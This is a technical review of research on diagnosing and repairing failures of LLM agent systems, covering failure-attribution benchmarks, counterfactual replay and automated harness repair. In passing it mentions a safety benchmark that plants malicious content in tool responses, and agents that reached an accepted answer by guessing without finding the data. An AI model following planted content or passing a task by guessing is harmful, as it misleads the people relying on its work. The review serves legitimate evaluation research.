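The method that best identifies the agent at fault is not the one that best identifies the decisive step. A model that reads the whole transcript at once can compare what all the agents did, which helps it pick the agent, but it has trouble singling out one step in a long text. Reading step by step allows closer examination of each action, but the model has to decide before it reaches the part that shows whether the team recovered. On the long transcripts, reading the whole transcript came within five steps of the labeled step 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for reading step by step.

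The methods can be combined. When the model first read the whole transcript to name an agent and then examined only that agent's steps, it found the exact step in 12.3% of the long transcripts, up from 7.9% for reading step by step, but used 70% more tokens. No method found more than a few of the labeled steps in transcripts with 93 steps or more.

The results are more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures, which may be enough for a team to decide which agent to improve first.

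These figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025. The reasoning models of that time, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o. *FALAT* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 found the exact step in 38.8% of the short transcripts and 18.9% of the long ones. The FALAT method, which searches along the dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% and 29.1%, and it came within five steps in up to 53.4% of the long transcripts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) found that exact-step accuracy on Who&When was still low for every model it tested and did not rise steadily with model size.

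### What fuller records add

The Who&When transcripts contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If a checking agent approves a flight that costs too much, the transcript may not show whether anyone had told it the price limit. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from these transcripts.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failures from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a single agent, so TraceElephant treats its planning and tool-use functions as separate components. Each record includes the full input to every model call, the tool results, and a description of the system and its agents. Human experts labeled the failures using the point-of-no-return definition.

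To measure what the extra information contributes, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o investigate the failures using a small harness that let it look up the input and output of any step. They also gave it the correct answer or the test results.

| Information available | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system description | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
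| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline improvement of 76% is relative; the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. That is still a large gain for information that a developer can often record with little effort. Rerunning a few steps from each suspected point raised exact-step accuracy further, to 33.3%.

On this benchmark, reading the whole record at once found the exact step more often than reading it step by step (28.1% compared with 16.7%), whereas the step-by-step method did better on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step method did worse here because its inputs grew too long. The trade-off between the methods therefore depends on the records as well as on the task.

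Mistakes near the start of a run can be harder to find than later ones. In failed Magentic-One runs, accuracy in identifying the labeled step was 8% when that step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. A contradiction near the end is visible at once, but a poor division of the task may look reasonable until a later search fails.

### Checking a run against rules

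A judge that reads a raw transcript has to notice every problem and weigh them all in one pass. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which separates these tasks. It first turns the run into a graph, where each node records a step's purpose, reasoning, action and result, and links show which steps depend on which.

AgentScope then checks the graph against rules for ten kinds of failure, such as repeating steps, stopping too early or calling a tool incorrectly. A language model answers a narrow question for each check. For instance, if an agent says it will look up the ticket type and then calls the update tool, the model should report that the action doesn't match the stated purpose. Finally, a judge compares all the violations and picks the one that best explains the bad outcome.

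Bi and colleagues tested this on Who&When and on AgentErrata, their own set of 303 transcripts. They made AgentErrata by inserting a fault into successful runs to make them fail, so they knew where each fault was. The table compares AgentScope with whichever of the all-at-once and step-by-step methods did better in each case. The figures are percentages, and the judge had the correct solution.

| Transcripts | Model | AgentScope, exact | Simple method, exact | AgentScope, within 3 steps | Simple method, within 3 steps |
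|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata | GPT-4o | 28.4 | 10.6 | 48.5 | 25.7 |
| AgentErrata | GPT-5.1 | 29.7 | 2.6 | 50.5 | 18.8 |
| Who&When, short | GPT-4o | 31.7 | 23.0 | 77.8 | 73.8 |
| Who&When, short | GPT-5.1 | 25.4 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 79.4 |
| Who&When, long | GPT-4o | 25.9 | 15.5 | 34.5 | 29.8 |
| Who&When, long | GPT-5.1 | 22.4 | 20.7 | 29.3 | 41.4 |

The high scores on the short transcripts mean little when a guess can be off by up to three steps and still count as correct. These transcripts have at most ten steps, so a guess near the middle is correct for up to seven possible positions of the decisive step.

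AgentScope has a clear advantage on AgentErrata, but the test favors it because the inserted faults are of the same ten kinds that its rules check for. A single judge given the list of kinds found the exact step less than 4% of the time, so the list alone was not enough. On Who&When, AgentScope helped GPT-4o but gave GPT-5.1 no clear advantage. Bi and colleagues attribute the GPT-5.1 result to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope with GPT-5.1 often picked a later step in the same chain of errors. That explanation fits the cases they inspected, but it doesn't show that the later step was the better answer.

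### Following dependencies between steps

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph, but uses it to trace how one mistake leads to another. A language model lists everything that looks wrong, then links an earlier step to a later one if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and the earlier one was enough to cause it. The model then uses this graph to propose a decisive step.

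DCFA then examines the steps linked to that proposal. For step $i$, a model imagines that the first $i$ steps had been correct and predicts the final answer. Let $S_i$ be the similarity between that prediction and the true answer. The credit for correcting step $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i=S_i-S_{i-1}.$$

DCFA uses these scores to help select which of the linked steps to consider for its final choice. DCFA reruns nothing, so the credit depends on the model's prediction of what would have happened. The credit also estimates the effect of correcting every step up to $i$, whereas Zhang and colleagues' definition corrects step $i$ alone.

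In one Who&When transcript, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's symbols, and at step 9 the coordinating agent passed them on without checking. At step 12, another agent made up a solution from these definitions and answered "k" instead of a backtick. DCFA chose step 12 as the decisive step because the model estimated that better definitions alone would not have fully corrected the run.

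With the correct answer available, DCFA found the exact step in 44.8% of the short Who&When transcripts and 20.7% of the long ones, averaged over six models. The strongest earlier method that Wang and colleagues tested reached 32.3% and 16.7%. The difference is about 16 of the 126 short transcripts, but only about two of the 58 long ones. Most of the improvement came from the dependency graph. The imagined corrections added an average of 1.9 points on the short transcripts and 3.5 on the long ones, and increased the time per transcript from about 32 seconds to 300.

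### Disagreement about the labels

If experts would choose different steps as the decisive one, even a very good judge will often disagree with the benchmark's label, which limits the score a judge can get.

For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had helped cause each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts sometimes disagreed about what counted as a good approach. One might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept one that began by writing code.

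In and colleagues therefore ranked the steps by the number of experts who had marked them, and scored language models on how well they reproduced the ranking. On Magentic-One's failures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Asking several different models once each worked better than asking one model three times. In and colleagues attribute the low scores on earlier benchmarks to the benchmarks rather than the models.

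Their results support only part of that conclusion. The ranking score gives credit for steps that a single-label benchmark would count as wrong, so it can't show how much of the earlier error came from the labels. On TraceElephant, the experts' agreement before discussion on which step was decisive was 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. If the calculation counted all disagreements equally, however far apart the steps were, two experts chose the same step in roughly two thirds of cases or more. This much disagreement would limit a judge's score, but not to as low as 30%.

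### Omissions and faults in the harness

Some failures contain no harmful action. Suppose a customer's ticket allows a flight change, but the agent hands the conversation to a human instead of making the change. The agent could have completed the task at any point until the handover, so no earlier step made failure inevitable. Under the correction-based definition, the handover can still count as the decisive step, since making the change at that point would have turned the failure into a success.

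Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that only 66 (11%) of 596 τ-bench failures by agents running on Llama-3.1-8B contained an action that put the goal out of reach. The share depends heavily on the agent and the tasks. It was 2% for Llama-3.1-8B on τ-bench's retail tasks but 87% for GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench's phone-support tasks.

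For omissions, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, and this is usually at or near the end of the run. A rule that always picks the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their five sets of runs, and it beat every judge they tested on those sets. Much of the judges' error came from not being given this convention. When the researchers gave it to one judge, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

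Attribution scores are therefore hard to interpret without comparing them to rules of this kind. On the long Who&When transcripts, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time. With GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues' combined method was right 12.3% of the time on these transcripts, and none of their three single methods got above 8.8%. On the short transcripts, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. Several newer methods score far above that, so they must be using the transcripts' content.

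Most attribution methods can name only an agent's action, so they cannot identify a fault in the harness. In the earlier rebooking example, the harness dropped the employee's message about shared reservations, and the agent then split up two passengers. If correcting that booking made the run succeed, the model's action would count as the decisive step under the correction-based definition, even though the rule was no longer in the model's context. *ReCast* considers only the model's actions as candidates. A full record would at least show that the message was missing from the input.

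### Whether a failure has one decisive step

Many failed runs contain more than one error. Naagarajan and Streif count several marked errors in 81.1% of the TRAIL transcripts. Such a run could still have a single decisive step, because the other errors could be harmless, but someone has to decide which error was decisive.

Bi and colleagues describe a Who&When transcript in which the decisive step is hard to choose. The label marks step 4, where the web agent returned a page of search results without extracting the details the team needed. The team could still have recovered from this. At later steps, including 11 and 15, the agent kept clicking on the same page without learning anything new, even after it received clearer instructions. A content filter then blocked a request from the coordinating agent, and the run crashed. Bi and colleagues consider the repeated clicking more decisive than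 step 4, where the trouble began. A developer might reasonably want to fix both of these problems and the crash.

When any one of several corrections would have made a failed run succeed, a rule such as "take the earliest" picks out a single step, but the choice is partly a convention. *DeFA* (2026) instead compares how directly each step explains the failure.

Sometimes correcting a single step is not enough to make a run succeed. Suppose a customer wants a Wednesday flight and two bags, but the agent books Thursday and adds one bag. If correcting either mistake would not stop the agent from making the other, the run has no decisive error by Zhang and colleagues' definition. Wang and colleagues would choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most, which requires someone to decide whether the wrong day is worse than the missing bag.

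Assuming one decisive step is therefore reasonable for some failures, such as those caused by a single irreversible update, but not for failures in general. A ranked list of suspect steps, with a reason for each, would often describe a failed run better. Even correcting the top-ranked step might prevent the failure only some of the time, because the model samples its actions randomly and could still fail after the correction.

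## Replaying a run with one step changed

A transcript shows what happened before a failure, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Even a pattern across many transcripts may reflect how the test was built rather than a cause of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from a safety benchmark that plants malicious content where agents will come across it. The benchmark planted the content in a response from an outside service in 84.6% of the tasks they analyzed. The share among successful attacks was almost the same, 84.9%, so it doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

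Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly. An investigator restores the run to its state just before step $t$, changes the action at that step, lets the same agent continue and grades the outcome. In the earlier example of an agent that misread a basic economy ticket at step 2, the investigator would restore the conversation and the database to the end of step 1, insert the correct reading and see whether the agent now declines to change the flight. Replay actually makes the correction that is only hypothetical in the correction-based definition of a decisive error.

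### The placebo comparison

One success after a correction is weak evidence, because the agent's actions are partly random and it might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, an October benchmark for models that diagnose failures, therefore add a placebo. They put the agent's original action back at the same step and let the agent continue from there with fresh random choices. If the agent succeeds in $n_{\text{new}}$ of $k$ continuations with the new action and in $n_{\text{old}}$ of $k$ with the original one, the diagnosis scores

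$$\frac{n_{\text{new}}-n_{\text{old}}}{k}.$$

Suppose 7 of 10 continuations succeed with the new action and 3 of 10 with the old one. The diagnosis earns 0.4 and not 0.7, because the agent succeeded 30% of the time without it. Ten continuations of each kind still leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{10}}\approx0.20,$$

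so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. Halving the standard error would take about 40 continuations of each kind.

### Diagnosis after the fact

Canale and Soulis built OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop, so that they could restore any state exactly. In one kind of task, the agent has to work out the compensation for late deliveries under a policy with several exceptions, and the documents include an outdated version of the policy. Every tool gives the same result for the same state and arguments, so the software can rebuild an earlier state by rerunning the recorded actions from the start. Before it changes anything, it checks that every observation matches the recorded one byte for byte.

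The diagnosing model receives the whole run and is told that it failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. It can't pass advice to the agent, because the software removes or shortens free text. Canale and Soulis kept only tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three attempts, and only failed runs that rarely succeeded when the agent was restarted. This left 62 runs averaging 66 steps. For each diagnosis, they used five continuations of each kind.

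Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5, the worst, raised it by 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and increasing the effort improved Haiku's score by 15.2 points. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some runs contain several independent mistakes.

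Replaying the original action at a random step, as a placebo, led to success in 27.7% of continuations. Without the placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing could have scored that high. Accounting for the placebo can also reverse the ranking of two models. Continuations succeeded slightly more often after Claude Fable 5.1's corrections than after Claude Opus 5.5's (47.7% compared with 45.5%). But the agent more often recovered by itself from the steps Fable chose, and Fable's score was lower (36.1 compared with 42.9).

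In one run, the agent paid the right refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. The table shows three of the proposed corrections.

| Step | Replacement action | Successes, new action | Successes, original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

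A benchmark with a single labeled step would count at most one of the first two answers as correct, although both helped. The third answer replaced a correct refund with a wrong one. Replaying the original refund did fairly well because it gave the agent another chance to write the email.

Always naming the last step as the cause of failure works poorly under replay, although it scores well when the labels mark the point where an agent gave up. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. Naagarajan and Streif found something similar without rerunning an agent. They replayed the database changes from τ-bench failures to find the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right records. On the failures that had such a change, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

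### Intervening during a run

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models can prevent failures. A supervising model follows a run without seeing the outcome. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, it either lets the agent proceed or intervenes by replacing the action. It can intervene only once per run. The test mixed the 62 failed runs with 25 successful ones and deducted 5 points for every intervention.

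Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 27.5, which is too close to rank one above the other. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 18.1, the lowest of the five models. On the failing runs alone, and without the penalty for intervening, GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 30.6 points when it intervened during the run, compared with 45.2 points when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between the two.

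GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. Diagnosis is also easier when you know that a run has failed, which a live supervisor doesn't.

These results cover one simulated environment, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the researchers tried a stronger agent on 70 tasks, only three failures recurred often enough to consider, and none was stable enough to use. The scores therefore measure how well models repair the mistakes of fairly weak agents.

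### Changing what the agent remembers

Replacing an action can change both the world and the agent's record of it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, whose paper appeared in November, want to separate the two. They argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should restore the state, change only the history that the agent sees, and let it continue. They describe four kinds of change:

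- correcting an error in the history
- attributing the same text to a different source, such as the customer instead of the agent
- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error that was not there.

The second kind can reveal an effect that a transcript can't show. In an experiment they cite, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user or a tool than when it appeared in their own reasoning, although the wording was identical. Correcting the history works less well if the mistake has already changed the database, because the corrected history would no longer match the database's contents. In that case the investigator has to start the replay before the mistake.

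Replaying a run depends on restoring its state properly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then continued each run with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored files were identical to the saved ones, but the restored run still differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decides which calls fail. Once they saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

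Two simpler checks would have missed the fault. One is to compare five restored copies with one another, but these always matched because they all started from the same wrong position. The other is to compare final grades, which never differed because the program kept retrying failed calls.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose a reporting standard. A claim about the cause of a failure should come with continuations from a restored state, or with an estimate from a method validated on such tests. Researchers should also report how closely restored runs with an unedited history match uninterrupted runs. If the claim depends on reproducing one exact run, the restored and uninterrupted runs should match step by step. If it concerns average behavior, the two sets of runs should agree on a measure such as the success rate, within a margin set in advance.

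The second option may be the only practical one for models that run on a provider's servers. In a small test, none of four repeated calls to such a model reproduced its earlier output, while all 34 calls to a model under the researchers' control did. The researchers' main experiment didn't use a model, so it doesn't show that such hidden differences change how agents behave. They have not yet run a study that meets their standard. ReplayRCA meets part of that standard, because it verifies the restored environment and includes continuations with the original action.

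Strict checks can also reject usable replays. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, rebuilt 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps. The printed output, database changes and grading results all matched in 42 runs. That rose to 68 when the researchers reset the random-number generator before every step. Without this step-by-step reset, 25 of the 29 mismatches began with harmless differences in the text of login tokens, and at least 24 of these runs still ended in the right state. The other four had matching output and grading results but different database records.

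### Injecting an error into a successful run

Replay can also create failures whose cause is known. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark from July 2026, replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, adds an instruction to the agent's prompt that produces an error, and lets the agent continue. It keeps only the runs that then fail, which gives 12,326 failures, each labeled with the responsible agent, the step and the kind of error. According to *ReCast*, the runs come from 15 agent frameworks and contain 18 kinds of error. The earlier *AgenTracer* also injected errors, but it regenerated the whole run, so the steps before the error could change too.

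These labels rest on stronger evidence than a reader's opinion, but a single failure after an injection doesn't prove that the injected error caused it. If an agent succeeds from a given step 80% of the time, 20% of its continuations from that step will fail without any injected error. Running the continuation many times with and without the error would show how much the error changes the failure rate.

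The injected errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately, so it can't detect contradictions between steps. Using only the agent's reasoning, it found the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which was given whole runs, found it in 58.8% of the first system's runs.

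In that system, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the injected error in all but one run. Judges trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to rely on this side effect of the injection. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, includes both injected and natural failures. A classifier that saw one turn at a time located 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% and 54.5% respectively. The two groups also come from different mixes of tasks, since every coding failure was injected and most failures in tool-using tasks were natural. Among 468 failures in tool-using tasks alone, the wording of a turn still helped to locate injected errors but not natural ones. Injected errors are good evidence that a given mistake can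 cause a failure, but a judge that finds them may do worse on mistakes that agents make on their own.

### Judging a repair without running it

Most companies can't restore a real customer's run, but they may have the customer's complaint. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method that Huawei researchers published in November, starts from messages such as "The configuration specifies 42. Why did you use 40?" A language model looks for earlier steps related to the complaint and classifies each one as introducing the error, passing it on or merely displaying it. It can also suggest a necessary action that the agent never took. SIRCA links these steps in a graph that leads to the complaint.

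The model then proposes up to four repairs. To estimate the effect of a repair, SIRCA deletes the corresponding steps from the graph and measures how much of the path to the complaint disappears. A combination of $m$ repairs gets the score

$$0.50B+0.35S+0.15M-0.03(m-1),$$

where $B$ is the share of the path strength that the deletion removes, $S$ is the model's estimate of whether the repairs would resolve the complaint, and $M$ is higher when they change little. SIRCA uses this score, together with other measures of each step's responsibility, to choose the steps to blame.

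On the short Who&When transcripts, SIRCA found the labeled step 44.4% of the time, compared with about 32.5% for the best earlier method that Jiang and colleagues tested. On the long ones, its 13.5% relative improvement was only about three percentage points. These transcripts contain no complaints, so SIRCA instead used a message written from information about the failed task.

The only test with real complaints used 50 runs from telecommunications work. SIRCA found at least one labeled cause in 47.3% of them. On average, only 19.6% of the steps it named in a run were labeled causes, compared with about 23% for two simpler methods. Relying on users' complaints also misses mistakes that users don't notice. SIRCA tests repairs on a graph that a model helped to draw, so a missing link can make a useful repair look worthless.

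### Cost and strength of evidence

| Method | What has to run | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a transcript | A model or a person | A plausible explanation of the failure |
| SIRCA | Several calls to a model, but no agent | A model expects the repair to work |
| Who&When Pro | The agent, after an injected error | The run failed after an error at a known step |
| ReplayRCA | Ten continuations per diagnosis | The new action raises this agent's chance of success |
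| Edited history | Many continuations of each version | What the agent read affected what it did |

Canale and Soulis's study used 6,258 continuations, which averaged about six steps each. Testing one diagnosis took ten continuations, or roughly 60 calls to the agent's model. Testing one replacement at every step of a 66-step run would take 660 continuations. The agents were small models, and Canale and Soulis estimate that a leading model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Using a transcript reader or SIRCA to pick a few steps, and replaying only those, therefore takes less computing power than replaying every step.

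How many continuations each run needs depends on the question. Using one continuation of each kind instead of five would have changed a diagnosing model's average score by only 3.2 points, because the errors partly cancel over 62 runs. Explaining a single failure takes many more continuations, because there are no other runs to average over.

### What replay can't settle

Replay works best in a simulation, because an investigator can't restore a live website to an earlier version or take back an email that a customer has read. Recorded responses help only while the agent makes the same requests as before, and a new action often leads to requests with no recorded response. *Repair or Resample?* therefore guarantees a faithful replay only if the investigator can reset, isolate or restore everything outside the agent. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a search for the smallest change that makes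 a failed run succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the method predicts the later steps when it can't run them, which leaves the repair untested.

A very good replacement can also rescue a run in which the original action was harmless. Suppose an agent is about to open a customer's order, which is sensible, but will later refund the wrong amount. A strong diagnosing model could work out the right refund from the transcript and issue it at this step instead. The run would succeed, while the placebo continuations would still end in the wrong refund. The high score would be evidence that the new action works, but not that opening the order was a mistake. Canale and Soulis accept this, and say that a study of why agents fail also needs labels for the causes.

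*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a fairer test of the recorded action, in which the agent chooses again at that step. If its new choices usually lead to success and the recorded one doesn't, the recorded action was probably a mistake. The test can miss a mistake that the agent makes every time, because the new choices will fail too.

The same system can divide the blame between steps using Shapley values, which average how much each correction adds across every order in which the corrections could be made. In the earlier example of an agent that books the wrong day and leaves out a bag, neither correction alone rescues the run but both together do, so each mistake gets half the blame. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the system has so far been validated only on two artificial models of cause and effect.

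## From a diagnosis to a tested repair

Replay can show that a different action would have made a failed run succeed. But a developer can't correct every future run by hand, so the next step is to change the agent and test whether the change prevents the failure without causing new ones.

### The repair cycle

The agent described earlier split up two passengers on one reservation because a summary had dropped the employee's message about keeping them together. A developer can find this cause only with a record of what the model received at each step. Huo and colleagues would also record the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action the software carried out and the result. To recreate the situation, a developer also needs a record of the starting database and the versions of the model, prompt and tools.

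The developer then tries to reproduce the failure, which can be hard even with a good record. *Repair or Resample?* tested this on 536 failed runs of web tasks by three multi-agent systems, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. Rerunning the task from the start reproduced the failure in 68% of attempts. Replaying the recorded steps up to the suspected one, and letting the agents continue from there, raised this to 81%. If a failure occurs in only 30% of runs, three clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that it worked, because an unrepaired agent would also have three clean runs in a row 34% of the time.

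Next, the developer changes one thing. In the rebooking case, the developer could add a line to the prompt about shared reservations, add a tool that looks up travel companions, require summaries to keep every message from the employee, add a final check of the bookings, or use a stronger model. Any of these might make the failed task pass. The summary rule is the best first choice because it removes the cause and would keep other instructions from being lost too. If the developer changed the prompt at the same time, a pass wouldn't show which change had worked.

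After rerunning the failed task, the developer tests the repair on tasks that weren't used to develop it. Some should contain other late instructions. Others should be cases where the new rule could do harm, such as when an employee changes their mind and the summary then holds both the old instruction and the new one.

### Tests of new ability and regression tests

Anthropic recommends keeping two sets of tests. Capability tests contain tasks that the agent often fails, so that improvements show up in the score. Regression tests contain tasks that it already handles, so the pass rate should stay near 100%. Once the repaired agent rebooks shared reservations reliably, that task moves into the regression set to detect any later change that brings the failure back.

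According to Anthropic, a new team can start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. The set should include both tasks where the agent should do something and tasks where it shouldn't. For example, Anthropic tested Claude's use of web search with questions it should search for and questions it should answer without searching. With only the first kind, an agent that always searched would score perfectly.

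A single failure in a regression set doesn't prove that the latest change broke something. If an agent has a 98% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, it will pass all of them only 36% of the time. Rerunning the failed task several times with the old and new versions can distinguish a real regression from bad luck.

### Repairs compared with another try

A repair should fix more failures than running the agent again. *Repair or Resample?* compared several methods on its 536 failures. Methods that restarted the whole task had up to three attempts, while methods that changed a single step had one.

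| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no feedback | 3 | 6.9% |
| Ask the agents to find mistakes in their failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Have a separate critic review the failed answer | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice that fits the symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

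Asking for self-criticism and adding a critic both did worse than restarting without feedback. The targeted method did much better than random intervention or three fresh starts, so extra attempts can't explain its success. But the random interventions included no diagnosis, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing the right step or giving the right advice mattered more.

Even a passing answer may not mean that the failure was repaired. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never found the weather records, but when they started over, they guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the grader accepted it.

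*AgentDebug* describes a system that looks for the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. It reports a 26% relative improvement in task success across GAIA, a simulated shop and a set of household tasks. With that improvement, an agent that passed 50% of its tasks would pass 63%.

In *AgentDebugX*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues compared the system's successor with other ways to use one more attempt at a failed task. The successor repaired 13 of 73 failed GAIA tasks, while three self-correction methods repaired 4 to 6 each. Adding the 13 repairs to the original passes raises the overall score from 55.8% to 63.6%. This score assumes that someone knows which runs failed and that the successful ones stay successful. In *Repair or Resample?*, however, 39 of 54 successful runs failed at least once when the researchers repeated each one three times.

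Feedback can also help for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) controls for this by giving some agents feedback about an unrelated failure. The researchers planted bugs in the code that an agent used to query a shop's database, and had a model edit the faulty part. Edits made with relevant feedback repaired 90% of the answers that the bug had spoiled, while those made with unrelated feedback repaired 26%. But the edits were confined to the part known to be faulty. When the model could rewrite everything, about half of the rewrites behaved exactly like the original.

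The targeted edits also broke about 5% of the answers that had been correct. Suppose an agent passes 90% of its tasks and fails another 2% because of one bug. Repairing 90% of those failures would raise the pass rate by 1.8 points, but breaking 5% of the successes would lower it by 4.5 points.

Agents can fail even when given a correct diagnosis. *LEAF* (2026) restarted robot agents from failed attempts and told them the hidden cause of the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 then succeeded in 93% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 61%.

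### Automating the cycle

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had a model run the repair cycle. Their agent started with one tool, a command line, and attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 at least twice. One copy of GPT-5.4 read the transcripts and wrote a report on each task. Another edited the harness, but couldn't change the model or the grader. For each edit, it recorded the evidence, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The next round tested these predictions, and the system reversed edits that hadn't worked.

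After ten rounds, the pass rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0% with the model unchanged. That is a gain of six or seven tasks, and part of it may be chance, because Lin and colleagues report the best version's score on the same tasks that guided the edits.

Their harness also improved the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, so it isn't tied to GPT-5.4, but those tests used the same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which played no part in the edits, the pass rate rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more problems out of 500. The clearer benefit there was that the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

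The editing model was much better at predicting which tasks it would fix than which it would break. About 34% of the tasks it predicted it would fix did start passing, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that got worse, compared with about 5% for random guesses, so a developer who relied on its list of risks would miss most regressions.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether evolving an agent's harness works better than retrying the task. They gave each approach five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three models. When the agents couldn't see test results, the original harness averaged 68.2%. Letting the model pick the best of five attempts raised this to 72.3%, while five rounds of harness edits gave 67.4%. When test results were available, five independent attempts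 solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% for the edited harnesses.

Wang and colleagues then edited the harness using 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the edits. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a gain of a few points. They also ran fewer rounds than Lin and colleagues and switched off a component that looks for useful methods in outside sources. Still, the two studies together give little reason to expect large gains on new coding tasks.

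Harness edits worked better in long, unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover each game's rules, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its play and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools, notes and procedures. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2 in the same comparison. Each game gave frequent feedback, and the agent adapted its harness to that game alone, so these results don't show that a harness adapted to one game would help in others.

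### Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for harness repair. The model being tested, called the editor here, has up to 20 rounds to improve a simple harness for search, office and general tasks. It sees results and transcripts from 160 tasks, and the final harness is then tested on 448 hidden ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash always carries out the tasks, so a stronger editor can't raise the score by doing the work itself.

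Many tasks are useless for this purpose because the harness makes no difference to them. To find suitable ones, Huang and colleagues ran 2,329 candidates in 12 harnesses that models had developed on separate tasks. They measured the sensitivity of task $x$ as

$$\text{Sens}(x)=\operatorname{corr}\left(m_h(x),\,Q_h^{(-x)}\right),$$

where $m_h(x)$ is the score of harness $h$ on the task and $Q_h^{(-x)}$ is its average on all the others. A high correlation means that better harnesses tend to do better on this task. The researchers dropped tasks with zero or negative sensitivity, favored the most sensitive ones at each level of difficulty, and divided them at random between the visible and hidden sets.

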